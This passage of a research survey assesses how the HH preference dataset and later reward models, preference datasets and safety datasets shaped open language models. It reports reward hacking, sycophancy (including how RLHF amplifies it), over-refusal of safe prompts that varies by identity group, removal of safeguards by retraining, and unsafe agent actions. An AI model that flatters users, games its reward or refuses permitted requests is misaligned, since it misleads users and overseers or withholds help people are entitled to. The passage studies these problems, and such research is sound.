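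| Judge | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | HH helpful | HH harmless | Reddit votes (SHP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 65.2 |

The OpenAssistant reward model picked the answer annotators preferred about 68% of the time on both halves of HH, but only 53.8% of the time on Meta's helpfulness pairs. Those pairs were hard to judge, and Meta's own helpfulness model reached 63.2% on them. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators thought one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference.

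Unfamiliar answers explain only part of the gap. Meta built its reward models from Llama 2 chat models, while the two outside reward models used much smaller and older language models. Meta also trained its models on preferences from annotators who followed the same guidelines as those who labelled the test pairs. GPT-4 reached only 58.6% despite being far more capable than the other judges, so training on Meta's particular preferences probably mattered too.

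Stanford researchers trained SteamSHP on Reddit votes and the helpful half of Anthropic's HH dataset. It did much worse than random guessing on HH's harmlessness comparisons, as had Anthropic's own reward models trained only on helpfulness data.

Scores can be a poor guide to training results even when the reward model and the assistant being trained share a base model. In PPO tests by Malik and colleagues, the reward models that brought no improvement included ones built from Meta's finished assistant, which has the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the assistant the team was training. Results also got worse when a reward model had learned from different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

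Malik and colleagues also cite research showing that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. A model that gives a good draft 2.01 and a bad one 2.00 has ranked them correctly, but the difference is too small for the assistant to learn much from.

The Skywork results are a partial exception. The reward model that did so well with Qwen2.5-7B was built from Llama, and it beat a Qwen-based reward model half its size (52.3 against 50.2). A strong reward model can evidently work across model families, but developers can't be sure that a particular one will without running the training.

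### Who built the open reward models

The table lists the best-known open reward models and the chat models that developers trained with them.

| Reward model | Builder | Main training data | HH included? | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP (2023) | Stanford University | Reddit votes | Yes, the helpful half | No major one known |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | OpenAssistant volunteers | OpenAI's comparisons | Yes, in the second version | No major one known |
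| UltraRM-13B (2023) | The UltraFeedback team | UltraFeedback | Yes | UltraLM-13B-PPO |
| Starling-RM (2023–2024) | University of California, Berkeley | GPT-4 rankings (Nectar) | Yes, at least its prompts | Starling-LM-7B |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | Nvidia | HelpSteer2 | Indirectly | Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (2024) | Nvidia | HelpSteer2 with added preferences | Indirectly | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |
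| Skywork-Reward (2024) and V2 (2025) | Skywork AI | 82,000 public pairs, later 26 million | Indirectly, and in V2's raw pool | Rufus-Air |

The early open reward models used HH directly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes UltraRM as a version of Llama 2 13B trained on UltraFeedback, HH and other open data. The paper's experiments use UltraRM's scores as the true measure of quality, which shows how much some researchers trusted an open reward model at the time.

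Nvidia instead paid for new human judgements. Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated each answer separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons between pairs of answers. The annotators' raw judgements agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dropping outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner raised agreement to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

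The team trained a reward model on both kinds of judgement and used it for RLHF on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant. The resulting model scored 85.0 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard, the highest of any model at the start of October 2024. So a few thousand careful human comparisons could still help produce a leading chat model. HH's only known contribution was indirect, through the model described earlier that wrote some of the assistant turns in HelpSteer2's prompts.

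Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, selected 81,973 pairs from public datasets and collected no judgements of their own. About 73% of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the requests and the answers. The open reward model ArmoRM then scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones.

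Skywork's sources do not include HH, but HH is indirectly connected to the dataset through ArmoRM, which chose the winners in most of Skywork's pairs. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ArmoRM learned from Preference-700K, the open mixture used in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists 115,396 helpful HH pairs in that mixture, about 14% of the total. Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore had some influence on ArmoRM. Nobody seems to have measured this influence, which is probably small and would not show up in a search for models trained on HH.

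For the 2025 version, Skywork pooled 40 million public pairs and trained on the best 26 million. More than 99% of the pooled pairs contain text written by language models. The pool included HH pairs through Preference-700K, but the filtering may have removed them or reversed their labels.

### What RewardBench scores predict

Researchers had little basis for choosing between reward models until the Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench* (2024). Its 2,985 comparisons cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories.

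High RewardBench scores soon became poor evidence of a reward model's quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that moving from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of assistants trained with those models. The 2024 Skywork model that made the Llama assistant worse scores about 93% on RewardBench.

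One likely reason is that developers had been optimising for the benchmark and copying each other's winning data. Of the 20 highest-scoring models that the Skywork team examined, 16 shared the same starting reward model or had very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and less familiar than the original benchmark. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. In most categories a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. If a model ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the correct answer above all three only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time. Starling's 34-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.8 on the original benchmark and 45.5 on RewardBench 2.

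One new category tests reward models on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores. If it scored "red" much higher than "green", reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards always saying "red".

For reinforcement learning, RewardBench 2 is mainly useful for identifying reward models that are too weak to use. In the PPO tests, reward models that suited the assistant produced about equally good results across scores from 49.8 to 68.5. In *Lecture 8* of his post-training course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers train an assistant to raise a reward model's score, which stands in for how useful people find the assistant, and use a benchmark to estimate how good that reward model is.

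### Preference labels from AI models

Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in December 2022. A language model compares two answers using written principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices instead of crowdworkers' labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a later paper by Google researchers, tested the method partly on HH conversations. For helpfulness, people preferred the assistant trained with AI feedback to the SFT model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the assistant trained with human feedback.

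UltraFeedback is a downloadable dataset of AI feedback, containing GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Four answers form six pairs, so the dataset could yield up to about 380,000 comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* lists 340,025, which is more than twice the size of HH.

In October 2023, a team at the model-sharing company Hugging Face used UltraFeedback to build Zephyr-7B. The team fine-tuned an open base model from the French company Mistral on conversations generated by ChatGPT, then ran DPO on pairs that matched the highest-rated answer with one of the others. They needed no human preference labels or separate reward model, and Zephyr-7B outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat. After Zephyr, developers had little technical reason to choose HH over UltraFeedback for a general assistant, though OpenAI's terms remained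 an obstacle for companies.

Careful human labels can still train a reward model about as well as AI labels can. The Skywork team trained the same kind of reward model on each of 39 open datasets and mixtures and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which is AI-labelled, averaged 68.8. Training on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's newer human-labelled dataset, gave an average of 68.2, and training on HelpSteer2 gave 63.6.

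AI judges also improve when they have human examples to follow. The Skywork team had annotators check a set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models, then tested other labelling methods against the checked labels. On objective questions, language models working alone agreed with those labels 75% of the time, people without such tools 81%, and language models that first saw similar pairs labelled by people 93%. The comparison somewhat favours the last method, since the examples came from the same annotators as the checked labels. But reward models trained with human guidance also scored higher on the benchmarks, with 83.0 after eight rounds of data collection compared with 74.5 without it.

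Generated pairs can also teach models unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the open model Olmo 3 7B wrongly agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on pairs that simply ranked a stronger model's answer above a weaker one's raised the rate more than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

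### Rewards that need no preference data

The team behind Tülu 3 gave training with program-checked rewards its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, uses DeepSeek's report as one of its cases. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the required format, and avoided learned reward models because it found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It also tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning, but dropped this partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was right. DeepSeek still used learned reward models to train the finished R1 model on general requests, where no program could check the answer.

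Changes in the training algorithm also reduced the need for reward models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed no reward model for RLVR after the team switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Developers are now trying to use rubrics to extend the approach to open-ended requests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward. The criteria for a travel plan might be that it stays within the budget and leaves time to get to the airport. With this method, the reward depends on the judging model instead of a preference dataset.

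*MatrixReward* (2026) shows how this newer approach uses old datasets. The paper took 2,560 requests from UltraFeedback, used a DeepSeek model to write three to five criteria for each, and used a Qwen model as the judge. The DeepSeek model saw UltraFeedback's stored answers when writing the criteria, but GPT-4's ratings were no longer the training signal, just as HH's labels were not in later recipes.

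### The signals in current open recipes

Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2024, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, a sequence many later recipes followed. For DPO, the team collected answers from various models and had a language model judge them, much as in UltraFeedback.

*Olmo 3* keeps these three stages but changes the source of the preferences. For the version that reasons before answering, the team took 200,000 prompts and treated Qwen3 32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. No person or AI judge compared the answers. The version without long reasoning combines 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 judged by a GPT model, because the team found that the two types complemented each other.

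In the reasoning version's reinforcement learning stage, a program checks the answers to about 80% of the roughly 105,000 prompts. The remaining prompts are general chat, and a Qwen model scores the replies between 0 and 1.

In the 32-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 chat score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised the instruction-following score to 89.0, and a longer run raised it to 93.8, but the chat score fell to 74.2 and then to 69.1, its value before DPO. These results suggest that training on checkable rewards can undo some of what preference training adds, even when an AI judge scores a fifth of the prompts.

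*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different final stage. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with SFT and GRPO, using rewards suited to each field. It then replaced its usual mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each word. A specialist's reward could still reflect human preferences, but the final stage needs no preference pairs.

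Developers who are catching up can also take a shortcut through distillation, which means training their model on a stronger model's answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that when DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, it scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with only 47.0% when DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning instead. A developer that can distill a strong open-weight model has much less need for a preference dataset or a reward model.

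### How much comes from safety researchers

Lambert writes in his RLHF textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the lecture, he says more cautiously that "very few" do. In the textbook, he also names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences.

As Lambert points out, developers of new open models rarely publish the human judgements they use, and contracts with data suppliers often forbid it by default. Two older models are exceptions. Nvidia published the preferences behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct along with the annotators' guidelines, although Meta's earlier training of that model is not fully open. StableVicuna's reward model used only public comparisons, most of them with documented origins.

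Safety researchers' share of the public data has also shrunk, as the table shows for five collections that developers used to train open models or reward models. The last column covers OpenAI's comparisons, along with safety datasets from academic and nonprofit groups.

| Collection | HH share | Other data from safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| StableVicuna's reward data (2023) | 31% | none |
| Open data collected for Llama 2 (2023) | 11% | 13% |
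| Preference-700K (2024) | 14% | 3% |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | 0% | 8% |
| Olmo 3's DPO prompts, reasoning version (2025) | 0% | 6% |

The two largest contributors to the last column are now Peking University, with SafeRLHF, and the Allen Institute for AI, with sets of harmful and borderline requests such as WildGuardMix. Their data mostly teaches models when to refuse, so it supports claim A less strongly than HH's helpful comparisons did. All of HH plus OpenAI's summary and WebGPT comparisons could make up at most about 0.9% of Skywork's pool of 40 million pairs.

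These percentages understate the influence of safety researchers because they cover only data. RLAIF came from Anthropic, and much of the early work on learning rewards from human comparisons came from safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. UltraFeedback and Zephyr used related ideas with prompts from other sources and a commercial model's judgements. A developer starting today would rely heavily on safety researchers' methods, but could build a competitive assistant without any of the preference pairs they released.

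## Whether the released data made open models safer

A developer who trains on the harmless half of the HH dataset needs its chosen answers to be good examples of how to handle a harmful request. Chehbouni and colleagues, at McGill University and Mila, read 4,200 of those answers and judged fewer than one in eight acceptable. They also trained models on HH and measured the models' behavior, which makes the audit directly relevant to premise B1, that open-weight models became less harmful because of the released data.

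### What the "harmless" answers contain

The team first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted a random tenth of the chosen harmless answers:

- Acceptable (11.8%): the assistant declined to go along with the request or explained what was wrong with it.
- Unhelpful (44.5%): the assistant wrote nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information.
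- Harmful (43.7%): the assistant did what the user wanted or expressed harmful opinions about a minority group.

These shares follow from Anthropic's labelling method, in which workers picked the more harmful of two replies and the other was labelled "chosen". In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The chosen reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead. When one reply goes along with a request and the other is garbled, the garbled one is labelled "chosen".

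Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to two thirds of these requests, and the two replies in a pair are independent. Both replies will be harmful in 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of pairs, leaving the worker no harmless reply to choose. Anthropic's early assistant could have produced the same share of such pairs with a somewhat lower rate of harmful replies, since two replies from one model to the same request tend to be similar.

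Clearer instructions don't prevent comparisons in which both answers are unsafe. Meta gave its annotators written safety guidelines, yet Touvron and colleagues report that 35% of its safety comparisons were of this kind. But Meta recorded which answers were safe, so it could separate those pairs from the 18% in which only the preferred answer was safe. HH doesn't have these labels, and it gives every conversation the same weight, although the "attacks" range from requests for help with violent crimes to a question about whether time only flows forward.

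The audit's labels are uncertain. Its authors labelled the answers themselves, with only one person judging each. When they labelled 400 answers a second time, the overall shares barely changed, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unhelpful category may also be slightly too large, because it includes requests for more information, which are sometimes reasonable. Neither problem is big enough to turn 11.8% into a majority.

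### What models learned from the harmless half

To see how HH affects behaviour, the team trained three base models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. These are old enough to have had no extensive safety training, so any caution they showed afterwards probably came from HH. The team trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO, once using only the helpful half of the dataset and once using all of it. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts merely sound dangerous, such as a question about terminating a contract. The table shows the percentage of replies that counted as refusals.

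| Model | Unsafe prompts, helpful half | Unsafe prompts, whole dataset | Safe prompts, helpful half | Safe prompts, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.08 | 61.24 | 0.10 | 33.74 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40 | 44.24 | 0.08 | 16.00 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98 | 62.54 | 0.13 | 25.95 |

Adding the harmless half of the data made a large difference. All three models also refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones (1.8 times as often for GPT-2 and 2.8 times for Pythia), so they had learned something about which requests are dangerous. But the added data also made the models refuse many safe prompts. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately written to look unsafe, so the models would probably refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

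Many of the refusals look more like failures to understand the question than like caution. Given a question about terminating a contract, the Pythia model trained on the whole dataset generated an apology for not understanding, while the one trained on the helpful half generated an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the whole dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful half. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which doesn't distinguish refusals from failures to understand. The models seem to have copied the evasive answers that make up nearly half of the chosen answers.

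A second test used a classifier to detect toxic text instead of relying on key phrases. The team had each model continue thousands of sentences, 25 times each. When the opening sentence was toxic, GPT-2 had a 54% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation after training on the helpful half, and a 16% chance after training on the whole dataset. The other two models improved less. So the harmless half made these models less harmful, even if some of the improvement came from responses with less content.

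The over-refusal also varied by social group. The team took XSTest's nonsensical but safe questions about social groups and swapped in 50 identity terms. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe questions about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people. The likely cause is where the terms appear in the dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful half.

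To test this explanation, the team removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, about 4% of the dataset. GPT-2's refusal rate fell from 33.74% to 23.18% on safe XSTest prompts, but also from 61.24% to 49.18% on unsafe ones. Both rates fell by less for OPT. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before. Word associations therefore explain part of the over-refusal, at least in GPT-2, but much of it remained.

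These models are very small by current standards, and Anthropic had found that the conflict between HH's two halves affects larger models less. The models were also trained during SFT to imitate HH's chosen answers, which Anthropic warns against, so preference learning may not have caused all of the evasiveness. HH can make a model with no safety training much more cautious, but its small effect on Tülu 2's safety score suggests that it adds little to a model that has already learned to handle harmful requests.

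For the audit, Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Anthropic's 2022 paper, to see how researchers use HH. Fewer than half were about safety, and only 16 used the data. Half of those 16 used it to benchmark new training algorithms, with no safety aim. About half of the 100 papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an "alignment tax". Chehbouni and colleagues object that the field has come to see this trade-off as an unavoidable result of making models safer, although flawed data and oversimplified goals cause part of it. Results from Meta and Peking University mostly support their argument.

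### What safety training did for Llama 2

Anthropic's harmless pairs made up perhaps a fifth of the data for Llama 2's safety reward model. Touvron and colleagues attribute large improvements to the safety training as a whole and report little loss of helpfulness.

In one experiment, Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 0.1 million. With more safety data, the average safety score improved markedly and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they affected only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test. They were much more common on a set of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Meta scored the responses with its own reward models, which is less convincing evidence of a safety gain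 than an outside measurement would be.

Attempts to break the model provide better evidence. Over several rounds of attacks and retraining, the number of prompts an expert could write per hour that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about social groups, the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% afterwards.

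None of these results isolates the effect of Anthropic's pairs. Meta used the safety reward model alongside a few thousand example answers from its annotators and a technique called context distillation, in which the model answers a risky prompt preceded by an instruction to be responsible, then trains on its answer with the instruction removed. HH may have helped, especially while Meta was short of its own comparisons, but the published tests can't show how much.

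The same ToxiGen results include MPT-7B-Instruct, which relied on HH far more heavily. Its outputs were toxic 16.33% of the time, compared with 22.32% for its base model. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 21.25% to zero. MosaicML didn't cite safety as a reason for using HH and may never have tuned the mixture for it. Still, training a model to imitate HH's text did much less for its safety than Meta's full programme did for Llama 2's.

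### Labelling harm separately from helpfulness

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built *BeaverTails*, a dataset with the safety labels that HH lacks. They drew on more than 28,000 provocative prompts, many of them opening questions from the red-team transcripts Anthropic had released, and had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write several answers to each prompt they used.

BeaverTails annotators first decided whether an answer was harmful in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe 82% of the time, but agreed on the rankings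 only 61% to 62% of the time. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, about 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful, a share similar to HH's, but the harmful answers in BeaverTails are labeled.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), from the same group, describes a way to train on the two kinds of judgement. A reward model scores helpfulness. A separate cost model scores harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative ones for safe answers. Training looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays under a limit, which the paper writes as

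$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. A change that adds one point of helpfulness and one point of cost makes the model worse overall if $\lambda$ is 2, but better if $\lambda$ is 0.5. $\lambda$ rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under, so training can focus on helpfulness when the model is already safe enough. The team also tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100, and none worked as well.

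Ji and colleagues compared this method with training on HH, starting from Alpaca-7B each time. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original, so a 50% win rate would mean no change.

| Training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH, combined reward | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| New data, one overall preference | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| New data, separate labels and Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |

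This is the closest thing to a fair test of B1, because it holds the starting model constant and measures both helpfulness and harm. HH passes modestly, since the HH-trained model was safer and more helpful than Alpaca but often declined to answer or left out detail. Ji and colleagues take the bottom row as evidence that their dataset improves on HH. But in the middle row, where annotators gave a single overall preference, their data did hardly better than HH, so most of the advantage seems to come from separating the labels and from the training method that uses them.

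Repeating the process gave much larger gains. After each round, the team collected new judgements on the latest model's answers, and from the second round they also attacked the model to find new weaknesses. On the team's own evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after three rounds, and human judges rated the final model far more helpful. But the method limits the average harmfulness score, so a model can meet the limit and still give a few very harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its safety limit.

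The group's next dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), added severity levels, newer models and more careful labelling by people and AI together. It contains 166,800 preference pairs and 265,000 labelled answers, covering 19 categories of harm. The group trained three generations of Alpaca, built on successive Llama models, with each dataset and compared the results with the same models without this training.

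| Starting model | Harmlessness win rate, BeaverTails | Harmlessness win rate, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 92.5% |

The two datasets did about equally well on Alpaca 1, the model that wrote BeaverTails' answers. The newer dataset, with answers from all three generations, did much better on the other two. This fits the usual advantage of on-policy data and suggests that public safety data goes out of date as models change. Keeping the labels separate helped again, as the new dataset's harmlessness win rates were 0.4 to 5.7 points lower with single overall preferences.

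Anthropic deserves some credit for these results. Its red-team transcripts supplied many of the prompts in BeaverTails, which Microsoft later used in training its Phi models, and some of the prompts for the first round of Safe RLHF. The transcripts therefore helped make open models safer partly through the work of other researchers, who replaced the answers and the judgements.

### Models with the refusals taken out

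Open data and open weights also let people remove safety training. A developer can leave out the harmlessness half of HH, and in the audit no model trained without it refused more than 1.4% of the unsafe prompts.

Starting in 2023, some developers deleted answers that contained refusals or moral lectures from other public collections of example conversations and trained chat models on the "unfiltered" remainder. One stated aim was a neutral model to which others could add whatever alignment they wanted. Safety researchers also used an uncensored model to write 14% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, presumably because an assistant that refuses harmful requests is bad at inventing them.

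Developers now publish uncensored open-weight models in large numbers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 1,309 datasets associated with about 17,000 candidate models on Hugging Face, and treats "de-aligned" datasets, stripped of ethically aligned content, as a separate class. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. Output rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. These counts cover models of every origin, so they aren't evidence that HH contributed to any of them.

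Safety data can make an open-weight model less harmful for people who use it as released, but it offers much weaker protection against someone willing to retrain the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research has shown that bad actors can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Developers are trying to make open models harder to alter. OpenAI reported that even deliberately misused versions of its gpt-oss models stayed below its high capability thresholds, but the report describes the real-world value of such defences as uncertain.

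### How safe open-weight models are now

Open-weight models did much worse than the best proprietary ones in safety tests from 2026. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous questions about biology. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the questions it should have refused, followed by the smaller gpt-oss model at 37.1% and GLM 5.2 at 33.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, at 5.6%.

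The gap is similar when models act instead of talking. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Age matters too, since an old version of OpenAI's proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 93.3%. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, open-weight models took unsafe actions in 36.5% to 52.0% of cases, compared with 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most unsafe actions came in scenarios with no safe way to do what the user asked. Where there was a safe way, the open-weight rates were 12.0% to 21.5%.

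Average compliance rates can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that they complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking but 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject of the request explained 36% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model only 15%. The harmless half of HH groups many kinds of harm under one label, so developers cannot use it to check for such gaps.

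Over-refusal seems to be a minor problem in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured refusals on 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and gpt-oss-120b 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because the sample may still contain harmful requests. These rates aren't comparable with the audit's, which came from prompts chosen to cause mistakes.

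None of the 2026 tests compares models trained with and without HH, so they can't settle B1 directly. But every developer whose models were tested could have downloaded HH, and their BioTIER results still ranged from 5.6% to 47.1%. The difference must come from other things, such as how much safety training each developer did and on which subjects. HH would have helped little on BioTIER anyway, because biology was not among the ten main topics that Chehbouni and colleagues found in its red-team prompts.

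## What the releases did for research

HH has had little measurable effect on the safety of recent open models, so claim B relies heavily on its research premise, B2, that outsiders learned things from the releases that they couldn't have learned otherwise. Many papers use HH, but a study counts towards B2 only if it teaches something about safety and depends on the released material.

### What crowdworkers reward

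Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged. The team then used HH to test whether human judgements contributed to sycophancy.

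They took 15,000 pairs from the helpful half and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature mattered to the crowdworkers:

$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first reply shows more of feature $i$, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out judgements, about the same as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the 23 features capture most of what a reward model can learn from these labels. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful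 replies were also more likely to be preferred, other things being equal.

This is the best-known safety finding from HH, but it is weak evidence for B2 because it came from researchers at Anthropic, which already had the data. The paper's other experiments used the reward model behind Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions in the test, that model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a truthful explanation 45% of the time. Outsiders can repeat the HH analysis but not this test, because Anthropic never released the model.

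Outsiders have since studied sycophancy with open reward models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model makes the problem worse. For light training, their result reduces to

$$\text{change in agreement rate} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is how often the starting model endorses a user's false belief, $\Delta$ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user, and $\beta$ is the strength of the RLHF penalty. If $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, a model that agrees half the time becomes about five percentage points more sycophantic. One that agrees 5% of the time gains only about one point.

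To see how often $\Delta$ is positive, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N selection then made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment required open reward models but no particular release, since different models gave similar results.

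Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because people favour answers that match their own misconceptions. Anthropic collected HH this way. Researchers could test the conjecture by having other people relabel the same pairs, which is possible only because the text is public.

Preference labels do not fully explain sycophancy, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open checkpoints, including base models and models at several stages of post-training. Giving in to a user's objection was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model, including those at the SFT stage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, write that sycophancy research doesn't test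 whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

### Two sets of instructions in one reward model

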